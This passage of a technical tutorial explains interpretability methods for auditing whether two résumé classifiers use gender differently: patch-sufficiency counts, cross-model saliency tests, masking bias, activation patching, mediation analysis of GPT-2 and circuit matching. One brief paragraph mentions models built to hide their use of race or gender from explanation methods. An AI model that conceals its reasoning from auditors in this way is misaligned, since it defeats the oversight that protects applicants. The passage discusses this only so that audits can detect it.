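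The auditor should compute the interaction from logits. If each swap lowers the logit by 1, from 3 to 2 to 1, the effects add exactly and the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities, about 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, would give an interaction of 0.08. The interaction is noisier than the effect of a single swap because it combines four scores instead of two. If the errors in those scores are independent, the auditor needs about twice as many applications for the same precision. To compare two classifiers, the auditor computes the interaction for each, using the same names and templates, and subtracts one from the other.

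### Counting the regions that are enough

A photograph has far too many parts to test every combination. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, replaced the full test with a search. They compared 13 image classifiers on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, in three steps:

1. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and recorded the classifier's confidence in the class it chose.
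2. They searched for small sets of patches that keep at least 90% of this confidence when everything else is blurred. A set counted only if no smaller part of it also reached 90%. One photograph can have several such sets, which they call minimal sufficient explanations.
3. They removed patches from each set one at a time and kept going as long as the confidence stayed above half its original value. They call the reduced sets sub-explanations and counted them.

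A high count means confidence falls slowly as patches are removed, roughly as in classifier C. Jiang and colleagues call such networks compositional because they build a decision jointly from many parts. A low count means a set works only when nearly all of its patches are present. If a network also has many alternative small sets, they call it disjunctive because it needs all of one combination, but any of several combinations will do.

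| Network | Sufficient sets per photograph | Patches per set | Sub-explanations at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (same design, newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, with ideas from transformers) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

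The last two rows compare transformers of the same type, trained with and without distillation. In distillation, a network learns to imitate the outputs of another network, here a convolutional one. The distilled transformer had more sufficient sets, which were smaller, and about a fifth as many sub-explanations. For PiT-S, another transformer, distillation reduced the number of sub-explanations from 3,862 to 334. Attention alone therefore doesn't make a network compositional, and its training can matter more than its architecture.

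Jiang and colleagues traced much of the remaining difference to normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers. Layer normalisation rescales across all the channels of a network, while batch normalisation treats each channel separately. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced the count by nearly 80% in variants of both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Shrinking the area over which the networks combine information reduced it by about 40%. They suggest that batch normalisation allows a few strong activations to dominate, and the activations they plotted fit this explanation.

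Training seeds don't explain the gaps. Over three runs each, Jiang and colleagues counted 3,731 sub-explanations for DeiT-S (standard deviation 1,257) and 432 for the distilled version (standard deviation 65). But the count partly reflects the size of the sets. A set of six patches has 62 smaller non-empty subsets and a set of eight has 254, so a network with larger sets has more candidates to count. Set size can't fully explain the counts, since ConvNeXt-T has small sets and a very high count, but an auditor who borrows the method should still report both the number and the share of subsets that pass.

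Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that the 90% rule depends on the network's original confidence. If a network gives its chosen class only 20%, a set of patches passes with 18%, even if another class now scores higher. The objection matters less when the original confidence is above about 56%, because keeping 90% of it leaves the class with more than half the probability, so no other class can score higher.

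Kelly and colleagues instead looked for an approximately minimal set of pixels that preserves the network's top class, using 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The sets covered an average of 5% of the picture for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and 25% for Inception-ResNet V2, an older convolutional network. They acknowledge that their rule has the opposite weakness, since a set can preserve the top class with very low confidence.

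They also measured how much the sets of different networks overlap, using the Dice coefficient (twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets). Between the best networks of each architecture, it averaged only 0.14 to 0.30. Some of the low overlap comes from differences in set size. EVA Giant's sets cover 5.4% of a picture on average and Inception V4's cover 23%, and two sets of those sizes can't score above 0.38 even if the larger contains the smaller. Low overlap is also weak evidence that two networks use different features, because each comparison used only one set per network. For example, two identical copies of classifier B would both accept either "Python" or "team lead", but a search might return "Python" for one copy and "team lead" for the other.

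### Showing one model what the other highlights

Cross-testing asks more directly whether the parts that matter to one model also work for another. Jiang and colleagues did it as follows:

1. They made a saliency map of a photograph for model A, with a method that looks for small regions with a large effect on the class score.
2. They started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restored its sharp pixels step by step, in the order of A's map.
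3. They showed each version to model B and recorded its confidence in the class. The average height of the resulting curve is the score $s$.
4. They rescaled the score, because some models are more confident than others in general:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

Here $t$ is B's average confidence on the original photographs, and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. If $t = 0.80$, $b = 0.05$ and $s = 0.65$, the result is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

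When a picture of a bakery was partly covered according to Swin-T's map, Swin-T still gave the class "bakery" 83% and the distilled DeiT-S gave it 89%, but ConvNeXt-T gave it 14% and VGG19, an older convolutional network, gave it 8%.

A high score shows that the regions A relies on are enough for B to recognise the class, but not that B combines them in the same way. If the auditor restores "Python" and then "team lead", the "either" classifier reaches 1 after the first and the "both" classifier only after the second. Their curves have average heights of 0.75 and 0.25, although the classifiers share a map. The auditor should therefore compare B's score on A's map with B's score on its own map, and look at the whole curve as well as its average.

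A low score is harder to interpret because B may ignore what A highlights, or it may need those parts together with others that A's map leaves out. In the second case, cross-testing can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. For example, a map of the "either" classifier that marks only "Python" fails on the "both" classifier, but a map of the "both" classifier marks both words and so works on both models.

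The scores were indeed lopsided. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with VGG19's maps, but VGG19 scored only 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's. Each scored about 0.94 or 0.95 with its own maps. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those that newer networks use. But VGG19 might just handle half-blurred pictures less well. Its high score with its own maps doesn't rule this out, because the saliency method searched for regions that work for VGG19 under that kind of blurring.

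As a baseline, Swin-T models trained from different seeds averaged 0.87 on each other's maps, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Swin-T scored 0.82 on maps from ResNet50, only one standard deviation lower, so that score is little evidence that the two architectures differ.

For the résumé classifiers, the auditor can combine cross-testing with the name swap by keeping only the words that A's map highlights, in both Maria's and Mark's versions, and measuring B's swap effect again. If the effect shrinks, B probably drew on gender cues, or on words that strengthen them, outside A's highlighted words. If the effect stays the same, A's highlighted words are enough to produce it, though B may still process them differently from A, for example through different value vectors.

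### The objection that masked inputs are unnatural

Blurred pictures and texts with missing words are unlike anything in most training data, so a model's confidence may drop because the input is damaged and not because a particular part is gone. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, warned that blacking out pixels can bias the analysis in this way. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant regions, it changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy".

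The objection is serious for comparisons because one model may tolerate masks better than another. Kelly and colleagues treat a very small pixel set partly as a sign of this tolerance, because the model still recognises the class when almost the whole picture is gone. Jiang and colleagues repeated some of their counts with patches replaced by zeros instead of blurred. Swin-T's sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234, so Swin-T had about 6 times as many instead of 24. Swin-T lost confidence more gradually under both kinds of mask, but it needed larger regions than ResNet50 only when the patches were blurred. With zeros, the set sizes were 7.0 patches for Swin-T and 7.7 for ResNet50.

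One remedy is to fill the gap with something realistic. This is easy for gender cues. Replacing "Maria" with "Mark" leaves a normal text, so the four-way test needs no masks. For pictures, a second model can paint in a plausible background, but Sridhar and colleagues point out that such methods can add artefacts of their own.

Some architectures can leave out parts of the input instead of covering them. Jain and colleagues argue that transformers allow a more natural way to do this, and that using it makes the analysis more reliable. But when Sridhar and colleagues used the built-in missing-value option of XGBoost, a program that makes predictions from decision trees, the bias grew on two of their three tabular medical datasets.

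Developers can also train a model further on masked inputs, which worked best for the brain scans in the comparison by Sridhar and colleagues. The drawback for an audit is that this produces a different model. A classifier that needed both "Python" and "team lead" might learn during this training to work with only one of them, erasing the property the auditor wanted to measure.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation and leaves the model unchanged. They transform its logits $z$ for a masked input to $Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the predictions for masked inputs match those for the complete inputs as closely as possible. Across eight medical datasets of images, texts and tables, this often matched or outperformed retraining. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the input masked, since the bias depends strongly on how much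 is missing.

Deleting "team lead" should change the decision of a classifier that needs both words, but this correction pushes predictions back towards the original decision. The auditor should therefore fit the correction on applications with only unrelated words deleted. A simpler control is to delete the same number of unrelated words and subtract the effect of doing so from the effect of deleting the cues.

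The shape of a mask can also reveal the label. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked all inputs that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one and trained new networks on what was left. Depending on the saliency method, the new networks were on average 22 to 54 percentage points more accurate than the remaining inputs logically allowed. After accounting for educated guesses, the excess was still 4 to 21 points. They conclude that the methods had encoded information about the label in the pattern of masked positions. The models in a cross-test are not trained on the masked inputs, but a bird-shaped window in a blurred picture might still help them recognise a bird.

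Developers can deliberately exploit the unnatural inputs that masking creates. Sridhar and colleagues cite earlier work on models designed to hide their use of race or gender from explanation methods that rely on such inputs. A test made of ordinary applications with matching names and pronouns would be harder for such a model to detect.

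## Tracing the gender signal inside each model

The auditor can use activation patching to find which components cause a swap effect. This method replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run and measures how the output changes.

### Patching one component at a time

To trace the effect of a name swap in one classifier, the auditor needs three runs:

1. Run the classifier on Mark's application and save its internal values, such as the output of every attention head at every position.
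2. Run it on Maria's application and record the score.
3. Run it on Maria's application again, but overwrite one head's output with the output saved from Mark's run. The rest of the network then computes as usual from the changed value.

Suppose Mark scores 0.9 and Maria 0.5. If Maria's score rises to 0.8 in the patched run, the head accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 difference, or 75%. For a component $c$, this share is

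$$R_c = \frac{S(\text{Maria, with } c \text{ from Mark}) - S(\text{Maria})}{S(\text{Mark}) - S(\text{Maria})}$$

The auditor repeats the third run for every head and every multilayer perceptron, over all the name-gender pairs, and then does the same in the other classifier. The shares can add up to more than 100%. For example, if an early head copies gender from the name and a late head passes it on to the output, patching either one can restore most of the difference.

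When a pair's swap effect is close to zero, dividing by it turns noise into a huge share. Dividing the average change by the average swap effect is safer, done separately for each occupation if the effects have opposite signs. The two names also need the same number of tokens, because the patch copies values position by position.

### Mediation analysis of GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this kind of patching to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. Mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may give patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it may also affect their recovery. The aspirin is a mediator because the drug affects recovery partly through it. In a network, the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

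For a prompt $u$ such as "The nurse said that", they measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{he} \mid u)}{p(\text{she} \mid u)}$$

In their example, the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. They then replaced "nurse" with "man", which raised the ratio to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. (For professions typical of men, they put in "woman" and inverted the ratio.) Writing $z$ for the mediator, they defined three effects, each averaged over the prompts:

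$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Total effect} &= \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{man}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right]\\
\text{Direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{man},\; z \text{ from nurse}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right]\\
\text{Indirect effect} &= \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\; z \text{ from man}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect for the nurse prompt is about 93. Activation patching measures the indirect effect by keeping the text the same and changing only the mediator. The direct effect is the result of changing the text while keeping the mediator at its old value.

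To study neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The smallest standard GPT-2 had a total effect of 112.28 on these prompts, while a copy with random weights had 0.12. The effect therefore came from training, not from the architecture or the wording.

The attention-head experiments used sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two collections that test how a model resolves pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" links "she" to the nurse, as the stereotype suggests, and "was screaming" links it to the farmer. The experiments swapped "she" for "he" and patched each head's attention weights.

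Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as all 144, and the first six that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. Of the three strongest heads, head 10 in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype, head 8 in layer 5 to the words after that person, and head 6 in layer 4 to the other person. In the random copy, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads. But the total effect on Winobias was only 0.25, compared with 0.07 for the random copy, so this evidence is weaker than that from the professions.

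The choice of sentences also raised the total effect. Vig and colleagues left out sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small. On all 160, the total effect was 0.115. They selected sentences using each model's own effects, so the set differed between models. An auditor comparing two classifiers should use the same sentences for both.

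Among the neurons, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) and in the first layer. The indirect effects of patching neurons one at a time summed to only 4.0, but patching all of them at once gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other's effects. Some of this amplification may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If two neurons each multiply the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9 alone and both together have an effect of 99, although in logits their contributions add up. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under several other measures of bias.

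The choice of measure mattered more for BERT, which doesn't predict text from left to right and so has no obvious way to score a continuation of several words. A few heads stood out under one scoring scheme but not under another. If the auditor has to score two models in different ways, a difference in which heads seem important may come from the scoring.

### Where a head reads and what it takes from there

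In all but the smallest GPT-2, patching the attention weights of all heads had a larger effect than everything else combined. So for these sentences, gender affected the output mostly by changing which tokens the heads attended to. Vig and colleagues didn't patch the value vectors separately, but an auditor comparing two models with similar attention maps has to, because the maps don't show differences in the values.

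Let $A_j$ and $v_j$ be a head's attention weights and value vectors in Maria's run, and $A'_j$ and $v'_j$ those in Mark's. The auditor makes two patched versions of the head's output in Maria's run:

$$\text{weights only:}\quad W_O \sum_j A'_j\, v_j \qquad\qquad \text{values only:}\quad W_O \sum_j A_j\, v'_j$$

Two invented classifiers show why both are necessary. They have the same simple design as the earlier pair, with one head that reads a first name and the words "repaired" and "engines".

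| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for Maria | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Weights for Mark | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Values for Maria | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Values for Mark | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Maria's score | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mark's score | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Maria's score with Mark's weights | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Maria's score with Mark's values | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The two classifiers have the same attention map for Maria, the same scores and the same swap effect. Classifier A attends more to "engines" when the applicant is Mark. Classifier B attends to the same positions for both applicants but gets a higher value from Mark's name than from Maria's. An attention map of Mark's application would reveal A's mechanism, but no attention map would reveal B's.

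If swapping the name changes both weights and values, the effects of patching each alone may not add up to the effect of patching both. Suppose Mark's name gets a weight of 0.3 and a value of 1, Maria's gets 0.2 and 0, and the extra weight comes from a word with value 0. Patching only Mark's weights into Maria's run changes nothing, patching only his values adds 0.2, and patching both adds 0.3. The auditor should report all three numbers.

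A patch should also replace all of a query's weights together, because changing only the weight on the name would leave weights that no longer sum to 1, which softmax never produces.

In a deep network, a change in one head's attention weights may originate in another head's values. An early head might copy gender from the name to the last position, where it alters a later head's query and so shifts that head's attention. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a patch that helps to separate such cases from changes in the keys, by recomputing a head's attention scores from the query of one run and the keys of another. If the keys from Mark's run alone shift the attention in Maria's run, the cause lies in the positions the head reads from. If they don't, the auditor can patch the query and then trace which earlier heads changed it.

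### Equal attention for different reasons

Two attention heads can put the same weight on a name for different reasons. One might attend to any first name and the other mainly to female names. Query-key attribution, which Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic developed, splits an attention score into the contributions from each such reason.

It works because the score is a dot product. They first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If the vector at the query position is roughly a sum of features $f_a$, and the vector at the key position a sum of features $g_b$, then

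$$s_{t,j} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_a \sum_b \,(W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K g_b)$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the analyst sorts the terms by size. The full formula also has terms for constants and for whatever the features don't capture. When Claude 3.5 Haiku read about "Aunt Mary Sue" and later had to continue "Aunt Mary", two pairs contributed independently to the attention on "Sue". One matched "Mary" with "token after Mary", and the other matched names of aunts and uncles with each other. Kamath and colleagues call this account a dramatic oversimplification, because several other pairs also contributed.

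For the résumé classifiers, suppose a head in A gives Maria's name a score of 2, all from the feature "first name". A head in B also gives it a score of 2, but 0.5 comes from "first name" and 1.5 from "female first name". If the text has two other words, each with a score of 1, both heads put a weight of 0.58 on "Maria". On Mark's application, A's head still puts 0.58 on the name, but B's head puts only 0.23 on it.

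Attention to the same word can lead to opposite answers. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku in separate prompts whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. They found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads", which do so when they don't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" on the query side of these heads made the discordance heads attend to "banana" and changed the answer from yes to no. A map of the concordance heads in the yellow prompt would look much like a map of the discordance heads in the red prompt.

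The method explains attention scores but only partly explains attention weights, because each position's weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. A head may put more weight on the name because another word's score fell, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such cases by hand. Comparing two classifiers this way also requires a feature dictionary for each.

### Backup heads and disrupted networks

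Ablation is another way to test a head. It removes the head's contribution by setting its output to zero or to an average, but other heads may compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3 to 10% of all heads to alter Haiku's behaviour in the "Aunt Sally" example. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head takes over. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many.

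Backup heads can create an apparent difference between two classifiers. If both normally use the same kind of head but only A has a backup for it, the head will seem to matter only in B when it is ablated. Repeating the ablation with the later heads frozen, and ablating groups of heads together, corrects for this.

Ablation can also overstate a head's role, because a network with a missing part may fail for reasons unrelated to gender. For this reason, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, require that ablating a set of heads removes the effect under study and that patching the set reproduces the effect in both directions.

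Li and colleagues tested Pythia-410M, a small language model, on prompts containing 200 symbols, a mixture of Bs and Cs, and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. When all the Bs came first, ablating a single head removed 91% of the effect and patching it reproduced 97%. When all the Cs came first, ablating twelve heads removed only 66% and patching them reproduced only 76%. Ablating random heads from the same layers removed 2 to 4%. The number of heads needed for nearly the same task therefore depended on the order of the symbols. If an auditor finds different heads in two classifiers, the next step is to check whether the heads differ just as much between two templates in one classifier.

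Patched runs can also be unnatural, because they combine Maria's application with an internal value from Mark's. But when the names are matched, the head really does produce that value on a nearly identical text, so patching is a milder intervention than setting the head's output to zero. The control with two names of the same gender is useful here too. If patching from Peter's run into Mark's changes the score as much as patching from Mark's into Maria's, the cause may be names in general or a disturbance from the patch itself.

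### Matching components between models

To compare the results for two classifiers, the auditor needs to know which of their components correspond. If both classifiers were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, head 10 in layer 5 started out the same in both, so the auditor can match heads by index. But fine-tuning can change what a head does, so the auditor still needs to check the matches.

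Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, ran mediation analysis on GPT-2 small and on two versions trained further to reduce gender bias. One version was trained on text with swapped gender words, such as "his" for "her". The other was trained with stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They also fine-tuned the original and debiased models to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset.

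| Model | Total effect | Total effect after fine-tuning on Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.865 | 0.122 |
| Swapped gender words | 2.046 | 0.116 |
| Stronger dropout | 1.858 | 0.092 |

Both debiasing methods reduced the total effect, and fine-tuning on Jigsaw reduced it much further. The indirect effects of neurons were concentrated in the first two layers (counting the word embeddings as a layer) and also changed most there. This agrees with Vig and colleagues' findings on neurons.

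The top attention heads, however, differed across models, even though all had the same base. They were in layer 0 for GPT-2, in layers 1 and 5 after training on swapped words, and in layer 10 after fine-tuning on Jigsaw. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that debiasing and fine-tuning may change how heads behave. But Vig and colleagues had found the strongest heads of the same GPT-2 in layers 4 and 5, so the ranking also seems to depend on details of the analysis. With only one training run per recipe, the experiment can't show how much the top heads vary by chance.

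The sizes of the total effects also call for caution. GPT-2's total effect is 2.865 over all professions, which is below both the 3.964 for male professions and the 30.227 for female ones, although an overall average should lie between the two. The 2.865 is also far below the 112.28 that Vig and colleagues reported with more templates.

However, the debiased versions of GPT-2 scored worse than the original on several tests of how strongly a model associates male and female names with topics such as careers or science. Jeoung and Diesner suggest this may be because debiasing targeted pronouns and not names. A classifier that no longer reacts to "she" could therefore still react to "Maria", and its developers might not notice if they tested only pronouns.

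Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) give a better-controlled example of matching by index in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied how Llama-7B, a language model from 2023, keeps track of objects in a text. A prompt says that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on, and then asks what box F contains. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy when all other heads were set to their average output. Then they tested the heads with the same indices in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

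| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of about zero, so the heads had kept their role. But the 72 heads don't explain the whole improvement after training on arithmetic. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

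Head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so the auditor has to match components by their causal effect. The auditor patches every component in both classifiers with the same name pairs, then describes the strongest ones by their depth, the position where they act, and whether their effect runs through attention weights or values. For example, "a late head that copies gender from the name through its values" could describe a head in either model. If A has such a head and a search of B, including groups of heads, finds no equivalent, the auditor has found a difference in mechanism.

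Matching layers between models is also difficult. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier work paired layers at about the same relative depth. They instead used prompts to learn which layers correspond. Across 42 pairs drawn from seven models, their method reconstructed one model's activations from the other's more accurately than previous approaches.

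### Patching from one model into another

So far, both runs have come from the same model. In cross-model patching, the analyst runs two models on the same input and copies an activation from one into the other. Because the input is the same, any difference between the two runs comes from the models. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that this method identifies where relevant information takes effect during a run, which is not necessarily where training changed the weights.

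Prakash and colleagues introduced the method to learn why the fine-tuned models track objects better. Copying activations of the circuit's heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B improved its performance. They conclude that the circuit works the same way after fine-tuning, but that the fine-tuned models encode the correct object's position better and so find the object more reliably.

This experiment is legitimate because the models share a base, so a given coordinate of an activation vector probably has a similar meaning in both. We can't assume this for separately trained models, even if their activation vectors are the same size. If you renumbered the coordinates inside a network and adjusted its weights to match, it would compute the same outputs. But an activation copied from the original network would have its coordinates in the wrong order, so the patched network would fail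 even though both networks have the same mechanism.

Even when two models share a base, the result depends on which part of the activation the analyst copies. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying one set of coordinates from a fine-tuned model raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a few directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. The first result alone would have suggested that fine-tuning had changed little at that layer.

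Some differences don't transfer through activations. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) copies the stored keys and values for a prompt from a fine-tuned model into its base model. This was enough to produce the conventions and dispositions the paper studied, but the capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer. A failed patch therefore doesn't show that two models work alike.

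To patch activations between separately trained models, the analyst first has to learn how to translate one model's activations into the other's. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) maps the activations of models trained on different languages onto each other with a single rotation. At a middle layer, the rotation found the correct French counterpart for 98% of English items. But a good geometric match doesn't prove that the second model can use the translated activations, so the paper tests this separately by patching them in and checking whether the predictions change accordingly. An auditor should include a random rotation as a control. For most audits, it is simpler to patch within each classifier and compare the results.

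### Gender circuits in newer studies

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff made a comparison close to what the auditor needs in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026). They traced gender through five search models, which turn a query and a document into vectors and score the document by the dot product of the two vectors. For 118 queries that don't concern gender, they used documents in male, female and neutral versions. Male versions tended to score higher than female ones, and neutral versions higher than both.

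The researchers used activation patching, then path patching, which measures the effect of one component on another along a chosen connection. In all five models, the gender signal was already present in the word embeddings and reached the output through attention heads in late layers. Heads 3 and 11 of the last layer had the strongest effect in the three models based on DistilBERT, which has six layers, and in BERT, which has twelve. The head numbers probably match because DistilBERT's developers initialised it with layers from BERT. In the fifth model, MiniLM, the effect was weaker in each head and spread over more heads.

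The models still differed in how the gender signal reached the output, which comparing only their lists of important heads would not have shown. In models that represent a document with only the vector of a special first token, the late layers moved the signal from the gendered word to that token. The signal mostly stayed at the gendered word in models that average the vectors of all tokens.

Ablating the heads reduced the score gaps between neutral and gendered versions of documents, except where the gaps were largest. In those documents, the neutral word often appeared in the query too, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". These heads also match words between query and document, so removing them to reduce bias could make the search results worse.

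Their measure of a patch's effect is

$$\text{PE} = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1 + (S_{\text{high}} - S_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

where $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the scores of the two versions. The 1 under the root prevents tiny gaps from producing huge effects, but it also makes the measure depend on the scale of the scores. A patch that closes the whole gap gets 0.45 if the gap is 0.5, and 0.98 if it is 5. Before using this measure to compare two classifiers, the auditor should put their scores on a common scale. Chen and colleagues also filtered out proper names, so the study covers words such as "women" and "males" but not first names.

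Image models may have gender heads too. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) searched the 384 heads of a network that recognises occupations in photographs. The network classified 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. Ablating four heads in the last three layers reduced their measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly improved accuracy. Ablating random heads from the same layers didn't have this effect. The reduction is only about 5%, and Yasser and colleagues used the same measure to set the thresholds for selecting heads. They found that ablating a head can shift the bias towards another group instead of removing it. Age bias was harder to locate, so a method that finds gender heads may not find heads for other attributes.

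*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that language models differ internally. Its prompts introduce a technician as "they", then mention a customer as "she", and ask for the pronoun in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." A model can retrieve the technician's own pronoun ("they"), repeat the most recent one ("she") or follow the stereotype ("he"). Trinley and colleagues found internal traces of all three mechanisms in each of the six models they examined most closely, but the models differed in which mechanism was easiest to find and manipulate. In OLMo-2-7B it was retrieving the technician's own pronoun, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was following the stereotype.

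They used patching to locate heads, then ablated them. Some heads copy the pronoun linked to the occupation, whether that link comes from the text or from a stereotype. Removing 11 of these heads in OLMo-2-1B lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 0.07. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 11 such heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.96, no more than removing random heads did, so this copying seems to be spread more widely in that model.

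Other heads repeat the most recent pronoun. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing one of them raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90 on prompts where the customer's pronoun came first and the technician's came last.

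## Deciding whether two models run the same algorithm

After finding the heads that carry the gender signal, the auditor still has to determine whether the two résumé classifiers follow the same procedure. They could follow the same procedure using different heads, or use similar heads in different procedures. It is hard to tell in a large model because nobody can list all the procedures it might follow. Researchers have therefore studied tasks small enough that they can write the candidate procedures as formulas. In the best-known case, two teams examined the same pair of trained networks and reached opposite conclusions.

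### Two networks with the same circles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. For example, 40 + 30 gives 11. The networks were trained on 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs and tested on the rest.

The argument concerns two of these networks, each with one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron. One has constant attention, so it always reads both numbers with the same fixed weight. The other learned its attention weights in the usual way. Their attention maps therefore don't match. The plots that do match show the embeddings (initial vectors) of the numbers 0 to 58. In both networks, the embeddings lie on circles:

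$$E_a = (\cos wa,\; \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

Here $k$ is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on a circle, and each network has several circles with different values of $k$. Anyone who saw only these plots would probably conclude that both networks add the same way.

The natural guess is the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in a similar network. On a clock face, 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock, because the angles 300° and 90° add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°. The network adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer $c$. The logit for $c$ is

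$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$, since $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. Learned attention can do this because its weights and the value vectors they multiply both depend on the inputs.

Constant attention can't multiply the inputs, and Zhong and colleagues argue that the network with constant attention uses the Pizza algorithm instead, which takes the midpoint of the two embeddings:

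$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, or which slice of the pizza it lies in. A multilayer perceptron can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logit is

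$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

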